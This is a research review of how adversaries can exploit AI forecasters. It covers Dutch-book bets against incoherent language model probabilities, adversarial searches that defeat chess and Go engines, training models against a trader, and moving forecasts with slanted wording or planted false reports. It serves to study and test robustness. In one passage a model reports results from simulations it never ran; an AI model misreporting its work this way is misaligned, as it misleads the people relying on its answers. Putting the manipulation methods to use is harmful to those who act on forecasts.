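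The main experiment was larger and more favourable to the models. It used 469 groups of questions, some from Paleka and colleagues' negation, "and" and "or" checks and others from events with several possible winners on the prediction market Polymarket. Four small or mid-sized models answered every question in a group, and Kotawala replaced each model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. A random draw then decided which model's answer the system would use for each question. Four draws per group gave 1,876 assembled forecasts. Because each model's answers were already coherent, any contradiction in these forecasts had to come from mixing the models.

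The assembled forecasts were incoherent in 94% of cases with several possible winners, 66% of negations, 43% of "or" groups and 33% of "and" groups. The 66% for negations is out of a possible maximum of about 75%, because in a quarter of the draws the same model supplied both answers, which are then coherent by construction.

Kotawala measures a contradiction by the straight-line distance from the prices to the nearest coherent ones. This distance averaged 0.118 for events with several possible winners. For an event with four outcomes, that average corresponds to a guaranteed profit of about 0.06 per unit of stake.

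Different models disagree, so Kotawala repeated the test on a smaller sample with four separate runs of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the type of group; the rest had come from disagreement between models. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reduced the average distance on the Polymarket events from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of its assembled forecasts were still incoherent. GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode in this test, so the panel was weaker than it could have been.

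Telling the components about each other helped only partly. On 20 groups, Kotawala first showed each model only its own outcome, and the average distance was 0.519. When the models then saw the other outcomes, the other models' first answers and the rule that the answers must add to 1, the average fell to 0.298, but no group became coherent. A single model that sees all 14 stock questions does far better, probably because it sets all the prices itself. A model that controls only one price can't know how the others will respond. If four prices add up to 2.50 and each model tries to remove the whole excess by cutting its own price, all four prices will fall to zero.

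A central planner can avoid this problem. When Kotawala let a frontier reasoning model send out questions, read the answers and submit the final forecast, all 200 assembled forecasts were coherent. This took almost seven times as many calls to the component models as asking each question once. Giving the components web search results without showing them the related questions did not help; most of the 30 groups in that test were no better or slightly worse.

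Kotawala also estimated how much the contradictions hurt someone who relies on the assembled forecast. For 1,770 resolved bets, an imaginary bettor divided a budget among the events of a group in proportion to the system's probabilities. Each bet's score was the logarithm of the share placed on the event that happened. Making the probabilities coherent before betting improved the score by 0.115 per bet, equivalent to putting 12% more money on that event. The half of the bets with the smallest contradictions showed no improvement.

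The result depends heavily on how the bettor behaves. On the 1,252 bets in which exactly one event happened, the improvement was 0.168 for the bettor who divided the budget in proportion to the probabilities. For two other bettors, who made the probabilities coherent before dividing the budget, it was 0.006, which could be due to chance. A user who makes this correction therefore loses almost nothing. The first bettor does worse only because contradictory probabilities are a poor guide to dividing money. This differs from a Dutch book loss, since nobody in the experiment bets against the system.

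### Sure losses over time

A forecaster can be coherent today and coherent tomorrow and still lose for certain to someone who trades on both days. Suppose a forecaster gives a drug a 50% chance of passing a trial (event A) and a 60% chance of approval (event B) if it passes. The adversary knows that when the news of a pass arrives, the forecaster will raise its probability of approval to 80% instead of the 60% it had stated in advance. Both sets of prices are coherent on their own day. The adversary makes two trades now and a third only if the drug passes:

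| Trade | Pass and approval | Pass without approval | No pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now: buy 1 called-off bet on B given A at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Now: sell 0.2 of a contract on A at 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| After a pass: sell 1 contract on B at 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 | no trade |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The first and third trades amount to buying approval at 0.60 and selling it at 0.80, which earns 0.20 if the drug passes. The second trade moves half of that gain to the case where it doesn't pass. If the forecaster were going to lower its probability instead, the adversary would reverse all three trades. The forecaster is safe only if its new probability equals its old conditional probability, as Bayesian updating requires.

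To set this up, the adversary has to know in advance how the forecaster will revise its prices. That is a lot to assume about a person, but with a language model the adversary can often test the revision beforehand by opening another conversation, stating that the drug has passed and asking for the probability of approval. GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to repeat its answers suggests that this test could be quite reliable. It would fail if the operator replaced the model before the news arrived, or if the real announcement contained details the adversary had not foreseen.

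Reason and colleagues calculate how much the adversary can win, using a version of the argument by the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis that needs no conditional prices. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% probability today. It also gives equal probability to good and bad news tomorrow, and its forecast will be 70% after good news or 30% after bad news. Tomorrow's forecast therefore averages 50%, which is inconsistent with today's 60%.

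The adversary sells the forecaster a contract on the event for 0.60. The adversary also pays 0.50, the price the forecaster expects to quote tomorrow, for a second contract that will pay whatever that price turns out to be. Tomorrow the second contract pays 0.70 or 0.30, exactly enough to buy back the contract on the event. The adversary does so and keeps 0.10.

Let D be the difference between today's forecast and the average of tomorrow's, so that D is 0.10 here. For forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, D is the largest difference on any event. Reason and colleagues prove that the adversary can take at most

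D / (1 + D)

of the forecaster's starting wealth, or about 9% in the example. The limit comes from a rule that the forecaster must always be able to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold. If it starts with a wealth of 1 and the adversary trades s contracts of each type, the forecaster has 1 − sD left after the first two trades and may owe up to s. So s can be at most 1/(1 + D), and the loss is sD. No other set of fair-priced trades around a single update does better. The figure is a share of wealth and therefore not directly comparable with profit per unit of stake.

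This version requires a contract on the forecaster's own future price, which few forecasting services are likely to sell. The version with the called-off bet is therefore the more practical threat.

Reason and colleagues also measured incoherence over time in practice, though not in language models. They generated new data from a statistical model, updated the model on those data and recorded how its predictions changed. For a coherent model, the changes average zero. Their incoherence ratio divides the square of the average change by the variance of the changes, so it is 0 for a coherent model and 1 when systematic drift is as large as the response to data.

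Exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero on eight sets of tabular data. On the regression data, nearest-neighbour prediction had a median ratio of 0.47 and CatBoost, a popular decision-tree method, had 0.90. Accuracy again did not guarantee coherence. One version or another of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight sets, but on the five classification sets TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent, generally less accurate method.

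Another test used eight approximate models to choose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for making this choice always agree if a model is coherent. For these models, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. The loss from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its incoherence ratio.

### How language models revise their forecasts

The evidence on language models is more scattered. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes 2024 experiments on simple artificial data in which language models failed the same requirement, that today's prediction should equal the average of later ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with the theorem, so scale seems to help. Models also seem to become less consistent over long interactions.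 *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games with hidden information began with approximately Bayesian updates but drifted away from them as play went on.

A forecaster's revisions should also be unpredictable from its current forecast. If its high probabilities regularly fall after the next piece of news, an adversary can make money on average, though not with certainty, by selling at the high price and buying back later. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to reasoning models searching for good experiments. The models seemed to discard most of their initial belief when the first data arrived, and their later revisions were better calibrated. The best time to trade against such a forecaster would be just before it receives its first evidence.

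Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning makes models much more consistent. In a game of twenty questions about animals, they compared a model's beliefs after several answers with those implied by its judgments about each answer. The two diverged after a few answers without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers with it. Reasoning models also came close to the exact solution when identifying invented proteins from measurements with known error rates.

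Solving a harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, its answers were nearly correct.

In these tasks the model had all the evidence in one conversation. An adversary who trades over time needs a price before the news and another after it, and these may come from different conversations. So the good results with reasoning don't rule out the loss in the drug example.

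Fixing such inconsistencies may not improve the forecasts. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of getting language models to take in evidence, and measured how far each departed from the update that Bayes' theorem prescribes given the model's own stated probabilities. Some methods came close, while others looked like learned rules of thumb and often did better on the practical tasks that followed. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' stated probabilities describe the world badly, so calculating correctly from them gives a worse answer than a good rule of thumb. An adviser might reasonably keep the rule of thumb, but a trading program would have to weigh the better forecasts against the risk that an adversary exploits the inconsistencies.

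### What each test held fixed

These studies differ in what they split and in what they kept constant:

| Study | What separates the related questions | Held fixed | Varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Separate conversations | The stocks, the dates and, in most tests, the 14 events | Model, surrounding text, grouping of questions |
| Filbry and colleagues (coherence test) | Separate conversations | 30 scenarios and three rules | Model, one conversation or many |
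| Kotawala (main test) | Different models | The question groups, and coherence within each model | Which model answers which question |
| Reason and colleagues | New data | The target of the forecast and the amount of new data | Type of model and way of updating |
| Chen and colleagues | New evidence | The possible explanations of the evidence | Way of taking in the evidence |

In all of them, the researchers settled the questions or the rules for generating them before they saw any answers, and they had good reasons. Andrews and Sarkar can compare 15 models because all of them answered the same questions. If an adversary had adapted its questions to each model, a difference in profit might have reflected a luckier search. Researchers also know exactly how fixed events are logically related, so a program can find the best possible bets and nobody has to argue about whether two questions are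 really opposites. Adaptive questioning also costs money. Andrews and Sarkar's fixed design already took 365,100 queries, and they ran 14 of the 15 models only once per question to save on fees.

The adversary in these tests can therefore choose the best possible bets but cannot choose the questions. Even picking the worst group from an existing list would help the adversary. In a test of 100 groups like the one about stock market listings, Kotawala's unrepaired forecasts were on average 0.214 away from coherence, compared with 0.749 for the stock market group. An adversary able to ask adaptive questions could also have followed up on that group, for instance by dividing its four sectors into forty and asking about each in a new conversation.

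## Experiments in which an adversary searches for the failing questions

A searching adversary uses the forecaster's earlier answers to choose the next question. Anyone who asks enough questions will find some bad answers, so an experiment needs to compare the search with a baseline that asks the same number of questions drawn at random. It also needs to ask the failing questions again, because an adversary can't rely on a probability that appeared once by chance.

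The best experiments of this kind use chess and Go. Programs for these games play far better than any human, and the rules make it easy to construct positions that should have the same value.

### Chess positions that should have equal values

Besides language models, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that values each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the value should stay the same. In some positions, doing so changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points.

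An adversary could exploit this in the same way as different probabilities for two wordings of one forecasting question. Suppose a contract pays 1 if perfect play leads to a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Two values that differ by 0.5 on Leela's scale imply prices that differ by 0.25. An adversary who buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one earns 0.125 per unit of stake without needing to know who is winning.

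Such large contradictions are rare. Among 200,000 random positions without pawns, the value changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Fluri and colleagues also tested 400,000 positions from master games by swapping the two players' pieces, and found a difference above 0.5 in fewer than 0.01% of them.

They then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random positions and scored each by how much its value changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It kept the positions whose values changed most, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and scored the results. It restarted after at most 20 of these rounds and stopped after 50,000 positions, the same number as in the random baseline. The table gives the share of positions with each size of contradiction.

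| Difference in value | Random positions | Search, run 1 | Search, run 2 | Search, run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Above 1.0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The search found fewer small contradictions than random sampling, but four to ten times as many larger than 0.5. A tester who counted every difference above 0.05 would have concluded that the search failed.

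Random sampling found about five failures of 0.75 or more and the first search found about 45, but these counts are a little misleading. Many of the 45 may be near copies of each other, because the search breeds new positions from its earlier successes and so will repeat the same fault with variations. An adversary needs only one failure, so the size of the worst one matters more. By that measure, the search did better than random sampling in one run of three, when it found a difference above 1.

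Fluri and colleagues set the engine to give practically the same value each time it saw the same position, so the contradictions were not due to chance. The search involved chance, so its three runs differ. Giving the engine more computing time reduced the failures, but slowly. In a related check, an engine that examined eight times as many future positions had between a seventh and a third as many failures.

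Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that used similar checks on Stockfish, another superhuman engine. They concluded in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that the method was not yet effective at finding the engine's faults, and that the results could change drastically with the engine's settings and the choice of positions. They were concerned with faults in the program, and an inconsistent valuation may not be one, because the engine may still choose the right move. But someone betting at the engine's values could still profit from the inconsistency.

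Fluri and colleagues did not run a search on their forecasting questions. Their closest test on text used a language model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact from the case changed the prediction only when it was already close to 50%. But when they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. To choose that fact, an adversary would need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

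### Go programs that lose to weak players

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for Go positions in which one or two extra stones would mislead a program. The stones had to be meaningless, which meant they could move a stronger "examiner" program's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. Three amateur players looked at 100 of the resulting examples and quickly agreed that the stones didn't matter in 90 of them.

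The hardest test targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, running 50 look-ahead simulations per move. Lan and colleagues searched 19 games that an earlier program had played against itself. In 58% of the games, they found a position where the extra stones made KataGo's estimated winning chances wrong by at least 50 points, and in 68%, one where KataGo chose a losing move. Without any look-ahead, the figures over a wider set of games were 100% and 92%.

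Each game offered about 600,000 candidate positions, far too many for the slow examiner to check, so Lan and colleagues ruled out most of them with a simpler test. A meaningless change moves the true winning chances by at most 0.1, so if KataGo's new estimate is wrong by 0.5, it must differ from the examiner's estimate for the original position by at least 0.4. KataGo is quick to run, so they checked for this difference first, which eliminated more than 99% of the candidates. The search was usually over a hundred times faster than checking every candidate. An adversary facing a forecaster could similarly collect probabilities first and check the logic carefully only where the probabilities conflict.

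KataGo, the strongest of the four programs tested, beat Leela Zero in more than 99% of their games, but its estimate of the winning chances was easier to mislead. The search needed about 6,000 evaluations per game to mislead KataGo's estimate and about 38,000 to mislead Leela Zero's. KataGo was, however, the most robust of the four in its choice of move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object to Lan and colleagues' method because an opponent who could place stones on KataGo's behalf would have easier ways to win. The objection is fair if the goal is to win at Go, but it matters less for forecasting, where the adversary writes the entire question, including any background.

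Wang and colleagues restricted their own adversary to legal moves and trained it on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights, which is roughly the access a paying customer has to a language model. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against a version that played at a superhuman level. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

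Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the threat. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but this kind of attack rarely comes up when a program plays its own copies.

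KataGo is therefore a clear example of a system that plays very well against typical opponents but loses almost every game to one trained against it. The analogy with forecasting is limited because beating KataGo takes a whole sequence of moves, while a Dutch book needs only a few questions. A weakness in Go programs also does not show that language models have one of similar size.

### Bets against small language models

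Dragonevskiy comes closest to running such an experiment on language models. He first gave a fixed test to four small open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The test used 600 groups of statements, some about invented objects and others about real capitals, mountains and rivers. The groups covered negations, paraphrases, conjunctions, chains of comparisons and if-then arguments.

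Each model answered in several formats, including yes or no in Russian and true or false in English. Dragonevskiy calculated each model's probability for a statement from how likely the model was to begin its answer with one word or the other. The test did not cover forecasts of future events or probabilities that a model writes out as numbers.

He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit stayed below 0.05 in every model, and it did. The rows below the first come from a later, exploratory analysis of where the remaining incoherence was.

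| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median profit, main test | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median profit on negations, Russian | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median profit on negations, English | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean profit, Russian price against English price | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements with profit above 0.25, Russian against English | 25% | 4% | 13% | 7.5% |

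A negation pair can't yield more than 0.5 per unit of stake, so the smallest model's median of 0.472 is close to the maximum. That model typically gave a statement and its negation almost the same extreme probability. The overall median doesn't reflect this because the other types of group are easy to pass. A model that answers "yes" to everything with complete confidence is consistent on paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons, and fails only on negations.

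The contradictions also depended on the subject. On bets that used negations or paraphrases, the 7B model's median profit was zero for capitals, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. An adversary who noticed this after a few questions would stop asking about capitals.

Some of the apparent contradictions came from measurement errors. In one answer format, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", so the program recorded many answers backwards. Dragonevskiy discarded that run. He also left another format out of the later analysis because its answers were almost unrelated to the rest. Any search for large contradictions will tend to find errors like these. A trading program that misread the model's prices in the same way would still lose money, even though the errors are not evidence about what the model has learned.

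### Low incoherence through extreme confidence

Dragonevskiy found that the 7B model's near-zero median partly reflects extreme confidence. He scored the confidence of each answer from 0 for a probability of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. Most of the 7B model's answers scored close to 1. For every type of group, at least nine answers in ten scored 0.70 or more, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% or higher for one outcome.

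This model was almost as sure about invented objects, for which a reasonable probability is often 50%. If it gives a claim about an invented object 99.9% and the opposite claim 0.1%, the two probabilities are coherent because they sum to 100%, but they are badly overconfident.

Extreme confidence also increases the loss from a contradiction. If a model gives probabilities near 50% on questions about a river's length, a paraphrase may shift its price by a few points. If the model is always nearly certain, a paraphrase that changes its answer moves the price almost all the way from 0 to 1. This would explain how the median profit against the same model could be near zero overall but near the maximum on river questions.

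By contrast, SmolLM3 was more confident about real things than invented ones, so the Qwen models' problem may come from how they were trained rather than from their size alone.

### A trader that learns where to bet

In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy let a small neural network choose the bets. On each turn, the network divided one unit of money among eight pairs of statements. Four pairs were genuine, such as a statement and its negation. The other four were decoys, such as a statement and the negation of something unrelated. A decoy pair can have any combination of outcomes, so no bet on it can guarantee a profit.

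The trader learned from its profits, using the prices and some surface features, such as how many words the two statements shared. It was not told which pairs were genuine. At first it spent about half its money on genuine pairs, as it would have by choosing at random. By the end of training, that share had risen to 75% (range 70% to 79% over four runs).

This shows that a trader can learn to recognise profitable bets without a list of rules, though the task was fairly easy. A statement and its negation share nearly all their words, while the two halves of a decoy usually don't, so word overlap alone is a strong clue. But Dragonevskiy was training the model to become more coherent at the same time, so genuine pairs became less profitable as the trader learned. The trader also chose from eight pairs that someone else had written, so it couldn't follow up a promising answer with a new question.

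### Training a model against the trader

That experiment used the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, and Dragonevskiy penalised the model for the trader's profits. He had already tried this penalty with an exact calculation instead of the learned trader. For each statement, the program calculated the best bet on the statement and its negation, and the best bet between the Russian and English prices. The model also had to answer factual questions correctly.

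In two of the first four runs, the models became coherent but no longer tracked the truth, and did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. A model could answer 50% to everything, which avoids both types of bet, or give extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

He then added a second penalty, the Brier score on statements whose truth he knew, and ran the training ten times. Eight runs stayed healthy, the minimum he had set. He also did extra runs with the Brier penalty but without the trader, to separate their effects. This table compares the results on new statements.

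| Training | Median profit on negations | Mean profit, Russian against English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Factual questions and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Factual questions, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on factual questions alone raised the model's accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83% but did not make the model less exploitable. The Brier penalty reduced contradictions on negations, which makes sense because it pushes the probability of a true statement towards 1 and that of its negation towards 0. It accounted for more than half of the fall in median profit on negations, and the trader removed nearly all of the remaining profit. Only the trader reduced contradictions between languages. Accuracy with all three was 85%, so the added coherence did not measurably reduce it.

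The same settings worked less well on the 7B model. Contradictions on negations disappeared, but one run in four collapsed. The profit between languages fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of halving it. Weakening the trader's penalty or strengthening the Brier penalty prevented the collapse in four more runs.

He also repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. Its median profit on negations fell from 0.086 to almost zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Since no negation pair can yield more than 0.5, a mean of 0.076 implies that at least 5% of the pairs still yielded more than 0.05. An adversary who can compare prices before betting would look for those pairs, and a median near zero does not rule them out.

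The Phi model's training with the trader used only one Russian phrase for negation. With a new phrase, the trader's median profit against this model rose from less than 0.00001 to 0.005, compared with 0.126 against a model trained without the trader. Most of the protection carried over to the new wording.

Attempts to protect Go programs suggest that stranger changes could do more damage. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences of KataGo against the ring trick. KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training, after which KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 92% of its games.

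They then alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final version lost a few percent of its games to the attacks it had already faced. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended version, beat it 81% of the time at a superhuman setting. The new adversary used another variation on the ring. The third defence, a program with a different type of neural network, had the same weakness.

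Dragonevskiy calculated the best bet exactly for each of the two types of bet he trained against, so a new trader could not improve on his results for those types. But a trader could go beyond those two types by using a third language, a longer chain of reasoning or a question about the future. A fairer test of the trained models would freeze them and give a new adversary a budget to look for other kinds of contradiction.

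### An adversary that writes its own checks

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues proposed an adversarial agent that writes checks it predicts the forecaster will fail, so that the checks change as the forecaster improves. They worried that a model rewarded for passing a fixed set of checks might learn to pass them without becoming a better forecaster.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of this agent for real-world forecasting questions. The two closest studies of language models this year both used questions fixed in advance. Filbry and colleagues recorded only whether a Dutch book existed, because raising the stakes can make the loss arbitrarily large. To guide a search, a score must show whether one question is slightly worse than another, which a yes-or-no result can't do. The guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate would work well as this score.

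The harder part is probably checking the logic. Dragonevskiy's statements came from templates, so his program could determine exactly which outcomes were possible. An agent that writes freely about elections and trade deals will sometimes label two questions as exact opposites when they aren't. A language model can filter out many such errors, as in Paleka and colleagues' fixed tests. But a search selects whatever looks most contradictory, so it would concentrate on the errors the filter misses.

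### A test design with numbers

The missing experiment would not require many queries. If each group contains three questions, such as the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of "A and B", 6,000 queries would cover 2,000 groups, with every question asked in a new conversation.

The test needs two baselines with this budget. One uses 2,000 groups built from typical questions on forecasting sites. The other uses 2,000 unusual groups that a language model writes without seeing the forecaster's answers. Comparing the two shows how much damage unusual questions do by themselves.

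The adversary uses the same language model but works in 20 rounds of 100 groups. After each round, it sees the prices and guaranteed profit for every group. It then writes eight variations on each of the ten most profitable groups and adds 20 new ones. Three independent searches would show how much the result depends on luck, which visibly affected the chess experiment. The two baselines and three searches take 30,000 queries.

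The next step is to draw up a shortlist from each of the five sets. If 1% of the groups contain a logical error, each set has about 20 faulty groups, which could easily take all the top places in its ranking. People who haven't seen the prices should therefore work down each ranking until they have 20 groups whose logic is sound. They should count close variations as one group, because otherwise the whole shortlist could show the same failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, offers a model for this part of the search: a method for games that collects many different kinds of failure instead of refining a single one.

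Random variation alone can make an adversary's search look successful. If a forecaster were coherent apart from random errors of about three percentage points in each answer, an adversary's average profit on 2,000 pairs of an event and its negation would be about 0.017. The worst pair would yield about 0.075, more than four times the average, even though the forecaster had no lasting contradiction to exploit.

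To rule this out, the testers keep the bets they chose from the first answers, ask every shortlisted question ten more times, and calculate what those bets would have earned at each new set of prices. A group is confirmed only if its bets guarantee a profit all ten times, and its score is the average of those ten profits. If the forecaster's errors are as likely to be high as low, a coherent group passes with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, so 100 shortlisted groups would produce at most about 0.1 false confirmations on average. This step adds 3,000 queries, for a total of 33,000, or $330 at one cent per answer.

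The main result is the worst confirmed profit divided by the average profit on typical questions. These invented figures show how to read it:

| Source of the questions | Worst confirmed profit | Average profit on typical questions | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical questions | 0.06 | 0.010 | 6 |
| Unusual questions, written without feedback | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Searching adversary, middle result of three | 0.30 | 0.010 | 30 |

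Here the unusual questions raise the ratio from 6 to 10, and feedback from the forecaster's answers raises it from 10 to 30. The baselines matter because, even without a search, the worst of 2,000 results is usually well above the average. The testers should publish the profits as well as the ratio, since a ratio of 30 matters little if the average profit is only 0.0001.

Experimenters should also report the worst profit after 600, 2,000 and 6,000 queries. If it is still rising at the end, the adversary would probably find something worse with more queries. If it levels off early, the adversary's search may have stalled while the forecaster still had contradictions to exploit, as happened to some adversaries in the Go experiments. Tseng and colleagues found that several of their defended Go programs looked robust only because the adversary's training had got stuck.

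## Moving a forecast by wording and planted evidence

An adversary who only wants to move a forecast, not bet against it, doesn't need the forecaster's probabilities to contradict each other. Suppose a charity buys emergency grain whenever an AI forecaster puts the probability of a crop failure at 40% or more, and the forecaster currently puts it at 25%. A grain supplier publishes a false report of crop disease, the forecaster reads it and raises its probability to 55%, and the charity buys the grain.

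The forecaster can be perfectly coherent both before and after it reads the report:

| Event | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crop fails | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| The crop does not fail | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Grain prices double, given a crop failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Grain prices double, given no crop failure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grain prices double | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The probabilities in each column could come from a single distribution, so neither column allows a Dutch book. If the forecaster had no reason to doubt the report, it also updated correctly.

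If the forecaster also trades, the supplier can buy a contract on crop failure at 0.25, publish the report and sell at 0.55, earning 0.30 whether or not the crop fails. This resembles the sure loss over time in the drug example, except that the supplier writes the news instead of waiting for it. The profit depends on how well the supplier predicts the forecaster's reaction.

### What a consistency check can notice

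A consistency check detects a manipulation only if it makes related prices inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives A and "not A" 0.50 each, and a remark in the question raises A to 0.70. If the remark also lowers "not A" to 0.30, the check finds nothing. If "not A" stays at 0.50, the prices allow a guaranteed profit of 0.10 per unit of stake. If the remark raises both to 0.70, the profit is 0.20.

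The guaranteed profit equals the distance from the forecaster's prices to the nearest coherent prices. If the prices were coherent before someone manipulated them, the resulting profit can't exceed the largest shift in any one price. A profit of 0.20 would therefore show that at least one price had moved by 0.20 or more, but a profit of zero is compatible with a shift of any size. The irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar added to their stock questions raised the guaranteed profit, so they must have moved the answers unevenly.

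The paraphrase check tests whether a forecaster gives an event the same probability however the event is described, a property Filbry and colleagues call extensionality. The check can catch any effect of wording, even one that spreads evenly over all related questions, as long as the tester has a neutral wording for comparison. It doesn't work for planted evidence, because new evidence is supposed to change a forecast, and the rules of probability don't determine which reports a forecaster should believe.

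### Frames, anchors and leading questions

People tend to prefer a guaranteed outcome when a choice is about gains and to take more risks when the same choice is about losses. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested for this effect in Jev, an AI decision model that returns a probability for each option. Jev chose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. In one version of the task, it picked the guaranteed outcome in all 1,000 responses, so framing had no effect on its choices. But the loss frame lowered the probability of the gamble by 14 percentage points when the guaranteed option came first and by 7 when the gamble came first. This is the opposite of the human pattern, so an adversary who relied on human psychology would have moved Jev's forecast in the opposite direction from the one intended.

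These were probabilities of answer options, not forecasts, and the average effect was 11 points. If two wordings of a forecasting question got answers that far apart, someone who could trade at both prices would be guaranteed a profit of about 0.05 per unit of stake. A check that used only one wording would miss the shift.

An adviser's recommendation can change even when the probability is fixed. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models decisions with a stated chance of a good outcome and described the stakes as either gains or losses. The framing changed all seven models' advice. On the study's measure of risk, the average difference between the two framings fell steadily from 0.54 when the chance of a good outcome was 20% to 0.11 when it was 80%. The effect persisted when conversational wording replaced the fixed templates, and it was much larger than the variation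 between repeated runs. No check on the forecasts could detect this effect, because nothing is wrong with the forecasts themselves.

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models making numerical estimates could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and yielded to it when they had low confidence, even if they were accurate. If this also holds for probabilities, forecasts on open questions are the most exposed, because a good forecaster should have low confidence there. The negation check would catch a 70% anchor that raised the forecasts for both an event and its opposite, but an adversary who needs only one forecast won't ask for the other.

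Questions can also invite a particular answer. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), forms such as "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the person asking, so its main tests paired "Is it true that" with "Is it false that" instead. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) put survey questions to models in several ways, including "do you agree" and "don't you agree", and used a neutral choice between two options as the baseline. Both studies collected yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure how far wording shifts a stated probability. The negation check would detect a general lean towards "yes", just as it detected the effect of format when Dragonevskiy compared Russian and English prices.

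### Conditions that suggest a cause

An adversary can mislead people with a conditional question even if the forecaster answers it perfectly. Suppose a central bank usually cuts interest rates when the economy is weak, and a cut always makes a recession slightly less likely:

| | Weak economy (30% likely) | Strong economy (70% likely) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a rate cut | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of recession with a cut | 40% | 4% |
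| Chance of recession without a cut | 50% | 5% |

The correct probability of a recession is 33% given a cut and 7% given no cut. An opponent of rate cuts can publish these two numbers side by side, and readers will conclude that cuts cause recessions. If the bank always cut rates regardless of the economy, the probability would be about 15%, and if it never cut them, about 18%. All four numbers are correct and consistent with each other, so a consistency check would not flag them.

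Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, separate these two kinds of question: natural conditionals, about what to expect on learning that something happened, and interventional conditionals, about what to expect if someone makes it happen. They tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which they could run a thousand times to find the true probabilities. In an epidemic simulation, the prompt stated plainly that part of the population would receive a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. So models can take an intervention into account when the question spells it out.

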